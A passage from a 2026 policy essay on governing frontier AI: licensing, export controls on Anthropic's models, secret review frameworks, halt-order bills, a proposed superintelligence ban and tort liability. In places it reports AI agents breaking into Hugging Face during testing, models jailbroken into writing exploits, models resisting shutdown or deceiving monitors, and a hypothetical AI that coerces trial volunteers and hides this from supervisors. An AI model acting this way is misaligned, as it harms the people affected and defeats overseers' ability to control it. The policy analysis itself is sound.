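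Nuclear licensing is slower still. NuScale, a designer of small reactors, spent more than $500 million preparing its application for design approval, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety review took about three and a half years, ending in 2020. An AI model held back that long would be obsolete. Delay can also lead to deaths, because a coal plant may keep running if a reactor never opens. Kharecha and Hansen (2013), in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution by 2009.

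No accident at an American commercial reactor is known to have killed a member of the public through radiation. Licensing is part of the reason, but nobody can say how large a part. Cheap gas and construction overruns also stopped many reactors that licensing had not blocked.

Drug and nuclear regulators broadly agree on how to measure safety in their fields, but AI regulators have no such agreement. If a drug company treats 3,000 typical patients and none suffers liver failure, statisticians can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Nuclear engineers estimate how often each pump and valve will fail, and they aim for less than one damaged core in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. A hacker, by contrast, searches for the one prompt that gets past an AI model's safeguards and can then share it with everyone else, so 3,000 failed attempts to get past them don't give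 an official a comparable limit on the risk.

Testing agents is even harder. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) quotes Kapoor's example of an agent that books a flight. A test that checks only the booking would miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way.

Without a good test, it is hard to know whether a delay is worthwhile, because reasonable experts' estimates of the chance of disaster differ by more than a factor of 100. In the earlier example, a release has a 1% chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster, so the expected harm is $50 billion. Suppose the public would gain $2 billion from having the model a month sooner. A one-month review is then worth its cost if it would prevent the disaster at least 4% of the time, because 4% of $50 billion is $2 billion. But if the chance of disaster is 0.01%, the expected harm is $500 million, and even a perfect review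 would cost four times what it saved.

In China, a company must pass a security assessment and register before it offers a chatbot to the public. Under a 2024 technical standard, the model has to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it ought to refuse, many of them political. This test is measurable, but it mostly addresses dangers other than catastrophic risk. Hundreds of services have registered, so approval before release is clearly workable at scale. China's system also shows how approval can become a means of controlling speech.

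### The June order and the export controls

Some American officials had publicly compared their plans for AI oversight to an "FDA for AI", as Tech Policy Press recalls. An early draft of President Trump's executive order would have made review compulsory, and a later draft allowed 90 days for it, according to Tom's Hardware. The order he signed on 2 June 2026 was much milder. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gives the full text, which sets up this process:

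1. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
3. The developer and the government together select those partners, to help them strengthen critical infrastructure.

Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits only what officials can do under that section. Another part of the order preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws.

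The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June: Fable 5, for general use with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, for a small group of partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June, the department sent the company a letter ordering it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company could not check users' nationality quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone.

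The government did not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal authority for it. Under that act, the department can privately "inform" a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The department had used such letters fairly often for chip exports to China, but never on this scale.

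The administration's reason was that hostile actors might "jailbreak" the models (get round their safeguards), according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The concern arose from a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic disputes that this was dangerous. It found that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

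If that finding is right, blocking Fable did little to stop attackers, who could have used another model. The finding also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, since no American licence would have bound Kimi's developer. But it comes from the company with the most to gain from it, and the government has not published evidence that would let outsiders check it. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that more than 100 cybersecurity researchers publicly objected to the ban, saying it was hampering legitimate defensive work.

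On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for a first group of American organisations. Bove puts the group at more than 100 companies and federal agencies, while DW describes it as a small group of cybersecurity firms. On 30 June, Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable became available again worldwide the next day, 19 days after the letter.

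Lutnick's second letter said a licence was "no longer required" to export the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on how it would release current and future models. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also refuses harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre agreed that both the old and new safeguards were very strong.

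This had most of the parts of a licence (evidence, a decision, conditions and withdrawal of permission) but lacked a published criterion and a hearing. Anthropic had to persuade officials that the models were acceptable, but the two sides had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak was. The company has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Such a score could fill part of the gap that Guha and colleagues identified, but it covers only misuse and would not help an official judge whether a model might act dangerously on its own.

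Anthropic didn't object to the government having the power to block releases. It wants a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It argued that if officials recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no frontier developer could release anything.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

The government used the same informal power on OpenAI on 26 June. OpenAI had planned a general launch of its GPT-5.6 models but agreed to a government request to start with a few trusted partners. About 20 partners got access, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Stack. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objects that such a process "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders". The administration approved a broad launch 12 days later, on 8 July.

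OpenAI was also open to government review. On the day Trump signed the order, it had called for compulsory testing of the most powerful models before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Unlike the request in June, a law would at least set out in advance what a company had to do and bind its competitors equally.

The administration completed its voluntary framework by its August deadline and presented it to companies at the White House on 4 August. The companies that attended, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to it, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. The White House decided not to publish it, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) points out that companies outside the process would have to guess what it contained.

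The public knows about the framework only from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During a review of up to 30 days, the company would limit its own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part. They encouraged companies to send models that were nearly ready for release rather than early versions, so most of a model's internal use could happen before anyone in government saw it.

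The framework leaves out open-weight models, which is hard to justify on safety grounds. The government can make a company switch off a closed model, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, so the case for checking a model before release is strongest when its weights will be open.

The government has good reason to classify the tests themselves, since a list of the hacking skills that worry it could help attackers and let developers train models to look weak at them. It has much less reason to hide the timetable, the grounds for a decision or the way to challenge it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" in an interview with Fortune (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups asked for the framework to be published. The White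 House had still not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### Political favour and punishment

Critics from opposite ends of American politics say the result is a licensing system that no law established. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that the export controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer. On this view, OpenAI could not safely have refused the request it agreed to.

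The administration can answer that it asked OpenAI for a short delay, and that Congress gave it the power it used against Anthropic. But Congress passed the 2018 act with exports in mind, and the Commerce Department used it to take a product away from American customers too. That goes well beyond what people normally mean by an export control.

Suspicion that the government singled Anthropic out has some basis. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Amodei had also resisted a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report that Bove cites. But the government lifted the controls within three weeks and also delayed OpenAI's launch. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The public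 evidence doesn't settle whether politics affected the decision, and outsiders have almost no way to find out because the criteria are secret.

An official with this power could abuse it without refusing to approve a model. The think tank imagines a president who names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, or who delays a company's model while letting through a competitor's because his family has invested in the competitor. He could also secretly demand changes to what a model says about politics. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the government switched off its best product, so it had a strong reason to settle quickly whether or not the government was right.

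The courts offer companies limited protection. The June order creates no rights that a company could enforce, and the 2018 act exempts most decisions under it from ordinary judicial review, although a company can still bring constitutional claims. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override whenever the executive restricts a model. Those protections would slow the government in an emergency, but a law could let a short suspension take effect at once and require officials to justify it to a judge within days.

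### Who would do the testing

The federal testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until the administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by comparison, spends roughly $900 million a year.

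In April 2026, the government hired a director for the centre and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. By November the centre still had no permanent director, and the head of its parent institute was filling in. The centre had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why.

Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. An evaluator that answers to the White House is badly placed to contradict it, whether the president wants to approve a favoured company's model or block a critic's, though some people think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

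The institutional objection that Guha and colleagues raised has become more serious in at least one respect, because the government now makes decisions about individual models while the office best equipped to advise it has a tiny budget and no permanent head. The FDA's experience after 1992 suggests that reviewers should be funded before companies are legally required to wait for their decisions.

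### A charter for every AI company

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, published the most demanding licensing proposal on offer in October 2026. Her National AI Charter Act, an outline rather than a bill, is modelled on the licensing of national banks. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes the terms.

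An AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve its charter, and a new federal authority would approve smaller companies. Each charter would need renewal after ten years. Executives would certify safety and compliance every quarter, under penalty of perjury. The board would need a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both.

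The charter combines a company licence with a release approval. A company would have to demonstrate a high-risk system's safety in an isolated government facility before releasing it, and federal inspectors could later order the system shut down. Testing in isolation could reduce the chance of another breach like the one at Hugging Face, but only if developers also had to contain the model during their own earlier tests.

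Putting Congress in charge would prevent a president from granting or refusing the largest charters alone, but it would not take politics out of the decision. When the Second Bank of the United States sought to renew its charter in 1832, the renewal became a central issue in that year's presidential election. President Jackson vetoed it, and the bank's federal charter lapsed four years later. An AI company facing a vote every ten years would have a strong reason to win support in Congress, and a failed vote could close it for reasons unrelated to safety.

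The proposal does not define an "AI company". The term might cover only a handful of frontier developers, or it could include any software business that has trained its own model. Under the broader definition, Congress could have to vote on many firms that pose no catastrophic risk, since a valuation of $1 billion is only about a thousandth of Anthropic's. The outline also does not explain how the ban on owning both infrastructure and AI systems would apply to particular corporate structures. For example, Google designs chips, runs data centres and trains frontier models, and the outline does not specify which of these it would have to give up.

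## Orders to halt a model, and bans

Under a licensing system, a developer must wait for permission, while under a halt power it can train and sell models freely unless the government orders it to stop. Officials therefore don't have to review every harmless model, but they must notice a dangerous one in time to stop it.

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can already ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model on the EU market, and can fine a developer that refuses. In the U.S. Congress, the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders, and the House's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give a similar power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Under Anthropic's draft bill, as Baker Botts summarises it, the Commerce Department could only ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and no other agency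 could suspend one.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | A listed incident that has already occurred | Foreseeable, near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 people killed or seriously injured, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control | The Commission finds it necessary and appropriate |
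| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | Federal judge | European Commission |
| Speed | At once, without notice if the danger is too close | As soon as practicable after the order | As fast as the judge acts | No fixed timetable |
| Internal use | Covered, as is training | Doubtful | Probably covered | Generally not covered before the model is on the market |
| Court review | Only after a final order | On a petition filed within 60 days | Before the halt | After the decision |
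| Expiry | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | None stated | Presumably up to the judge | None stated |
| Largest penalty | $10 million a day; ten years in prison if wilful | $20 million a day | Presumably contempt of court | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### An emergency order, day by day

Suppose an assessor warns the Secretary of Commerce that a new model may be helping someone attack power grids, and the Secretary serves a provisional order on its developer on 1 March. Under the text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, events could run as follows:

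1. The order takes effect on 1 March, on a preliminary judgement that the danger is imminent. The Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this in an emergency by explaining why in writing.
2. By 4 March, Congress receives a copy.
3. The developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. If it asks on the last day, the Secretary must rule by 10 April, and has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
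4. The provisional order lapses on 15 April at the latest. To keep the model off, the Secretary must by then issue a final order with a written finding.
5. A final order issued on 15 April lapses on 14 July. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that date.

The developer can apply for release from an order at any point and must get an answer within 14 days. An order can also be partial. It might cover only one use or one group of customers, or apply only while a particular safeguard is missing.

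These orders would apply more broadly than most of the bill. They would cover any frontier developer, including one that spends heavily but earns too little to need a safety framework. They would also cover altered versions of the halted model and, unless the order says otherwise, later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not escape by distilling the model into a smaller one. A fine of $10 million a day is only about 6% of Anthropic's daily revenue at the end of July, so the threat of prison probably matters more.

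The bill's weak point is court review. Courts couldn't review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, except for claims that the law or the Secretary's authority under it is unconstitutional. An official could therefore halt a company's best model for 45 days, let the order lapse, and never have to defend it in court. The exception might not cover a claim that the official did this to punish the company for its politics. The bill also doesn't require provisional orders to be published. The June export controls kept Anthropic's Fable offline for less than half of the 45 days a provisional order could last, and HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) points out that Anthropic chose to cooperate rather than sue.

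The FRONTIER Act would still improve on the handling of the June controls, which House members of both parties had to demand an explanation for (Duncan, 2026). The Act would require written reasons for a final order. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act. But an agency could claim another reason, such as keeping technology away from foreign nationals, and argue that this limit did not apply.

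Anthropic's design removes most of the danger of abuse, because officials must persuade a judge before halting a model. This need not take long, since judges can issue temporary orders within days or even hours. The greater difficulty is that a judge with no technical staff would have to weigh a forecast about a model against the views of the developer's experts, who know the model far better. Officials could instead be allowed to issue a provisional order that lapses after a week unless a judge confirms it. This would keep the speed of the FRONTIER Act and leave much less room for abuse.

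Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating over the same choice. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would let the government block a release and let the company challenge the decision in federal court. The deal stalled over disagreements with Anthropic, which objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power, according to a Punchbowl report relayed in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*.

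### Which incidents count

The Kill Switch Act lets the department act only after a "covered incident", a fairly broad term. It can cover a model interfering with a shutdown, hiding an action from monitoring or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, even if nobody is hurt. It can also cover any unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's financial threshold.

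Broadband Breakfast lists it as an open question whether the bill would cover a breach like the one at Hugging Face, because the bill excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing" and because of its condition about third parties. The department could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment" and agents that have broken into another company are no longer in one. OpenAI could reply that its evaluation was still "other structured testing", a phrase the bill leaves undefined. The condition about third parties is also ambiguous. OpenAI sells access to expensive models, so it would be a covered entity, but a court might apply the bill either to every expensive model OpenAI runs or only to those that customers can use.

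Excluding tests makes sense because developers would have a reason to stop looking for resistance to shutdown if they risked a shutdown order every time they provoked a model into resisting. A short amendment could end the exclusion when a model affects a system outside the test, and a second could cover models that a company uses only internally.

The other three designs have different gaps. The FRONTIER Act has no exception for tests, but the Secretary would have had to argue that a breach with no casualties showed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft would require a judge to accept much the same argument. The EU can generally halt a model only once it is on the market, and OpenAI had not released this one. It is therefore uncertain whether any of the four would have allowed a halt in July.

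### What switching off a model achieves

A halt works best on a hosted model, which runs on the developer's or a cloud provider's machines and which customers reach over the internet. The company can close accounts or stop running the model altogether. Anthropic cut off all its customers within about a day of the June letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). A training run is also easy to stop, and the company can save its progress and resume later.

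An order can do little about weights that people have already copied. The FRONTIER Act's orders bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts together with them. They do not bind a thief, or someone who has already downloaded the model and has no connection with the company. The Kill Switch Act covers companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something similar, so it might not cover a company that only publishes weights.

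The other limit is that an order may come too late. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the Hugging Face breach, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders. The Kill Switch Act would give a company 15 more days to report an incident, so after a similar delay the department might first hear of one about a month after it began. An order could then prevent a repeat, but not the original attack. A shutdown also cannot recover virus-making instructions that a user has already saved.

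### Stopping too early or too late

Officials can err by stopping a safe model that hospitals, banks and software companies rely on, or by waiting for proof until the damage is done. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the first concern on behalf of businesses. The Kill Switch Act tries to address it by directing the department to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one ability, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version.

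Suppose that halting a popular model costs its customers $100 million a day, so a 45-day order costs $4.5 billion. If officials fear a $5 trillion disaster, the halt is worthwhile even if it has only a 0.1% chance of preventing it. If they fear a cyberattack that would do $2 billion of damage and hurt nobody, the halt costs more than it could save. Both dangers are large enough to count under the FRONTIER Act. The amount of proof officials should want depends on the size of the disaster and on how much it would cost to reverse a mistake, but none of the three American designs adjusts its standard of proof for either factor.

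The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which leaves unclear how soon the disaster must be expected. Read literally, the definition requires the risk to exist now, but the disaster could be years away. For example, if a model has taught a group how to make a virus, the risk is already present even if the group would need 18 months to grow it. On that reading the Secretary could act early, but the emergency power would apply to almost any seriously dangerous model. A court might prefer the ordinary meaning of "imminent" and require the disaster to be close. Anthropic's draft seems to lean that way because it requires the risk to be "near-term", and a judge might well decide that 18 months is too far off.

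Because the Kill Switch Act allows a halt only after an incident, it does not require the department to prove that a catastrophe is likely. The department can therefore act on an early warning, such as a model deceiving its monitors. But if a laboratory's own tests show that a model can design a dangerous virus, and the model has not yet done so for anyone outside the laboratory, there has been no incident and the department cannot order a halt.

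### The proposed ban on superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw a whole class of AI, whereas halt orders deal with one dangerous model at a time. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 September 2026. It would permanently prohibit anyone from developing or deploying "artificial superintelligence", and would pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules.

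After the pause, developers would have to submit plans before development and get approval before deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The pause would therefore be followed by a licensing system. People who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as a legal action that permanently dissolves the company.

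Sanders and Casar changed their definition of artificial superintelligence within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary from early September, included any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some models already on sale arguably met that test. The later release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires a system to exceed human performance "across most domains". Both versions also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

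The bill also prohibits systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's examples are the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists others, including speeding up AI research and getting into secured systems without permission, but treats them as part of the definition of superintelligence. OpenAI's agents have already done the last of these, so the bill would prohibit some existing models if a single trait is enough. Whether a trait makes a model a precursor or a superintelligence also matters, because the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities from precursors but the destruction of superintelligence.

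The pause would end once the department was running and had established its rules and a process for reviewing models. This condition depends on what officials do rather than on any measure of safety. A president who wanted AI to advance quickly could end the pause within months by appointing a friendly secretary and issuing weak rules, while one who disliked the industry could prolong it by leaving the department unstaffed. A draft data centre bill from the U.S. Senate (2026) quotes a more demanding condition from Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others, who want a prohibition on superintelligence to last until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely.

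### Arguments for and against a ban

Audits, fines and halt orders work only if somebody can correct a mistake after discovering it. That may be impossible with a system that can outwit the people trying to switch it off. If such a system is possible, the only reliable time to stop it is before anyone builds it, and developers who cannot yet contain their present models have given little reason to trust them with a much more capable one. This is the best argument for a ban, and it doesn't require a disaster to be likely. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, an OpenAI safety researcher who supports the bill, as expecting superintelligence to go either "extremely right or extremely wrong". A Google DeepMind engineer, speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome.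 These opinions are informed, but they come from a few employees who signed a statement, and most of their colleagues may not share them.

A ban would also bind every American developer at once. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who each said in early 2026 that they would support a pause or slowdown if others joined. But both included other countries in that condition. Casar has acknowledged that some critics object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill directs the government to seek such an agreement, but the pause would not depend on one.

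The definition is the hardest problem, because nobody can measure whether a system exceeds humans in most domains until it exists, and a developer may not know in advance that a training run will produce one. Prosecutors would struggle to send someone to prison for a violation that nobody could have foreseen. Supporters can reply that the law could prohibit something observable, such as training with more than a fixed amount of computing. Another Senate bill, S. 2938, sets its threshold for advanced AI at 10^26 operations, according to the tracking site Congress Docket. A ban based on computing would be much easier to enforce but would have the usual weaknesses of a compute threshold.

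Verifying a ban is more manageable, at least domestically and for now, because few companies can build frontier models, they need enormous data centres, and their employees can report violations. Inspectors would find it much harder to detect research on better algorithms, which might eventually let a small group build a banned model with ordinary equipment. A ban could therefore delay such models more reliably than it could prevent them permanently.

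The bill's pause and its permanent ban would sacrifice different benefits. The pause would leave existing models in use, and Casar stresses that it would not cover all AI and that he hopes for medical breakthroughs. Patients would still lose whatever a better model might have discovered during the delay. The permanent ban is harder to defend because it would remain even if researchers learned to control superintelligence. Congress could repeal it, but Hinton and Bengio propose a ban that would end on proof of control, which would give researchers a target and would not rely on a future Congress to act.

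The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety advocacy group, praised the ban's sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach". Representative Ro Khanna, who co-sponsored the ban, plans a separate bill. Crowell & Moring describes it as prohibiting models capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors, until federal safeguards are in place. Investigators could check a company's records to see whether people or AI systems designed its next model, without first deciding whether that model was smarter than a human. President Trump would probably veto either bill. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that he told the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence".

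## Liability for harm

Audits, licences and halt orders depend on somebody judging a model before it does serious harm. Liability lets victims sue afterwards, and it prevents harm only if companies take more care because they expect to pay. The relevant law is tort law, under which people can claim compensation from whoever wrongfully injured them or damaged their property. Each American state has its own tort law, made mostly by judges, though legislators can change it.

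### When a stranger misuses a model

Suppose a stranger bypasses a model's safeguards, uses the model to learn how to grow a dangerous virus, and releases it. Thousands of people die, and one victim's family sues the developer for negligence, or failure to take reasonable care.

The family has to show that the developer owed the victim a duty of care, which should be fairly easy. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, so it doesn't matter that the victim never used the model.

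The family must then prove that the developer breached the duty. If the company broke a safety law, or left out a filter that all its rivals use, a court would treat that as strong evidence of carelessness. But following common practice is not a complete defence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio. Few tugs had one, but the court still found a breach because a radio cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. A court could apply the same reasoning to an AI safeguard that no developer had yet adopted.

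Causation is harder to prove. If the stranger could have found the same instructions in a textbook, the model made no difference. The family may not know which model the stranger used, or even that he used one.

The developer will also argue that the stranger's crime caused the deaths. Under the modern approach, that argument succeeds only if the developer could not have foreseen the crime. Developers have weakened the argument by publishing safety frameworks that list help with biological weapons as a danger to test for. But some courts have protected gun makers from lawsuits over foreseeable shootings, partly because the judges thought such liability would be bad for society. Courts in different states could therefore reach different results over the same attack. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found little or no case law on developers of general-purpose models.

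Negligence law may also give companies a reason not to look for dangers, because a record of what they found could help a victim prove that the company knew about the danger.

A case without an outside criminal would be simpler. In one of the 2024 article's hypothetical cases, a model being tested writes a computer worm, which escapes through a flaw in the test environment. The Hugging Face breach two years later was fairly similar, and no third party's actions came between OpenAI's conduct and the damage.

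### Product liability and strict liability

The family could also claim that the model was a defective product, for example because a better filter was available. In some states this is easier to prove than negligence, while in others the test is much the same. Courts have usually treated software as a product only when it is part of a physical object, but that may be changing. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a court let a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer go ahead, though it did not decide whether the chatbot was defective.

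Strict liability makes a company pay for harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. American law applies it to "abnormally dangerous" activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, and argues that frontier AI development belongs in the same category. People harmed by AI would then not need to prove that the company was careless, but they would still need to prove that it caused the harm.

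Courts rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities. They also tend not to apply strict liability to dangerous goods that the maker has already sold. This second tendency is a weaker argument against strict liability for a hosted model, which never leaves the developer's control, than for published weights.

### Why a company would decline a worthwhile safeguard

Suppose a $500 million safeguard would cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The expected harm falls from $10 billion to $5 billion, so the safeguard is worth $5 billion to society, ten times its cost.

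If a company can pay at most $50 billion, its expected bill under strict liability is $500 million without the safeguard and $250 million with it. The safeguard would cost the company $500 million and save it $250 million, so it declines. Its calculation would be the same for a $10 trillion disaster. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, because no court can collect the full damages from it. In the same Noema essay, Weil points out that once the damages would bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets.

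A negligence rule does slightly better here if courts work perfectly. A company that bought the safeguard would have taken reasonable care, so it would owe nothing even if the disaster happened. It would save the whole $500 million and break even. But it would refuse a safeguard that cost $600 million, even though society would gain more than eight times that amount.

### Weil's extra damages for near misses

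*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes making companies pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens, while they can still afford to. When a model causes a small harm in a way that suggests it could have caused an enormous one, the court would add punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss) to cover the larger risk.

His example is an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, who each lose $100,000. The jury also finds that using this system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion. The company would pay $10 million in compensation and $2 billion in punitive damages, with each participant receiving $20 million of the punitive damages.

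Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the general formula for one victim's punitive damages, *S*:

*S* = *N* × (*C*P ÷ *C*T) × (*E*P ÷ *E*A)

- *N* is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for the company to pay for, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the company trained or released the model.
- *C*P is this victim's own loss, and *C*T is the total payable harm that the company could have expected to cause.
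- *E*P measures how far precautions against this victim's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if halving the one halves the other, and 0.2 if halving the first cuts the second by only 10%. *E*A is the average for all the victims.

In the earlier example, *N* is $10 billion without the safeguard and $5 billion with it. If one smaller case is certain to come first, the company pays punitive damages equal to *N*. The safeguard saves the company $5 billion, exactly what it is worth to society, so the company buys it.

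If the smaller case is less likely, *C*T falls and the award rises to offset the drop. The table assumes that the safeguard doesn't change the chance of a smaller case.

| Chance that a smaller case comes first and succeeds | Company pays without the safeguard | Company pays with it | Average saving from the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| 50% | $20 billion | $10 billion | $5 billion |
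| 20% | $50 billion | $25 billion | $5 billion |
| 10% | $50 billion (of $100 billion owed) | $50 billion | Nothing |

At 10%, the award without the safeguard is twice what the company can pay, and the award with the safeguard takes everything the company has, so the judgment-proof problem returns. Weil suggests that a jury could estimate *C*T from the harm the system actually did. That would keep the awards payable but undercharge a company whose model rarely gave a warning.

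### Whether the small cases would come

Weil's proposal depends on small harms occurring before a catastrophe. He accepts that companies and their insurers may take too much risk if they are confident that no such harms will occur. A model that behaved well until it could do enormous damage would give no warning, so liability would do very little to prevent that damage.

The victims also have to win in court or, as in most claims, settle for an amount that reflects the award both sides expect. The bigger obstacle is current law on punitive damages, which generally requires malice or recklessness. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution. In the drug trial, a limit of nine times would give each participant $900,000 instead of $20 million. *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007)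 is also an obstacle, because it forbids juries to use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the lawsuit. Although state courts and legislatures could not remove a constitutional limit, Weil argues that they could drop the malice requirement.

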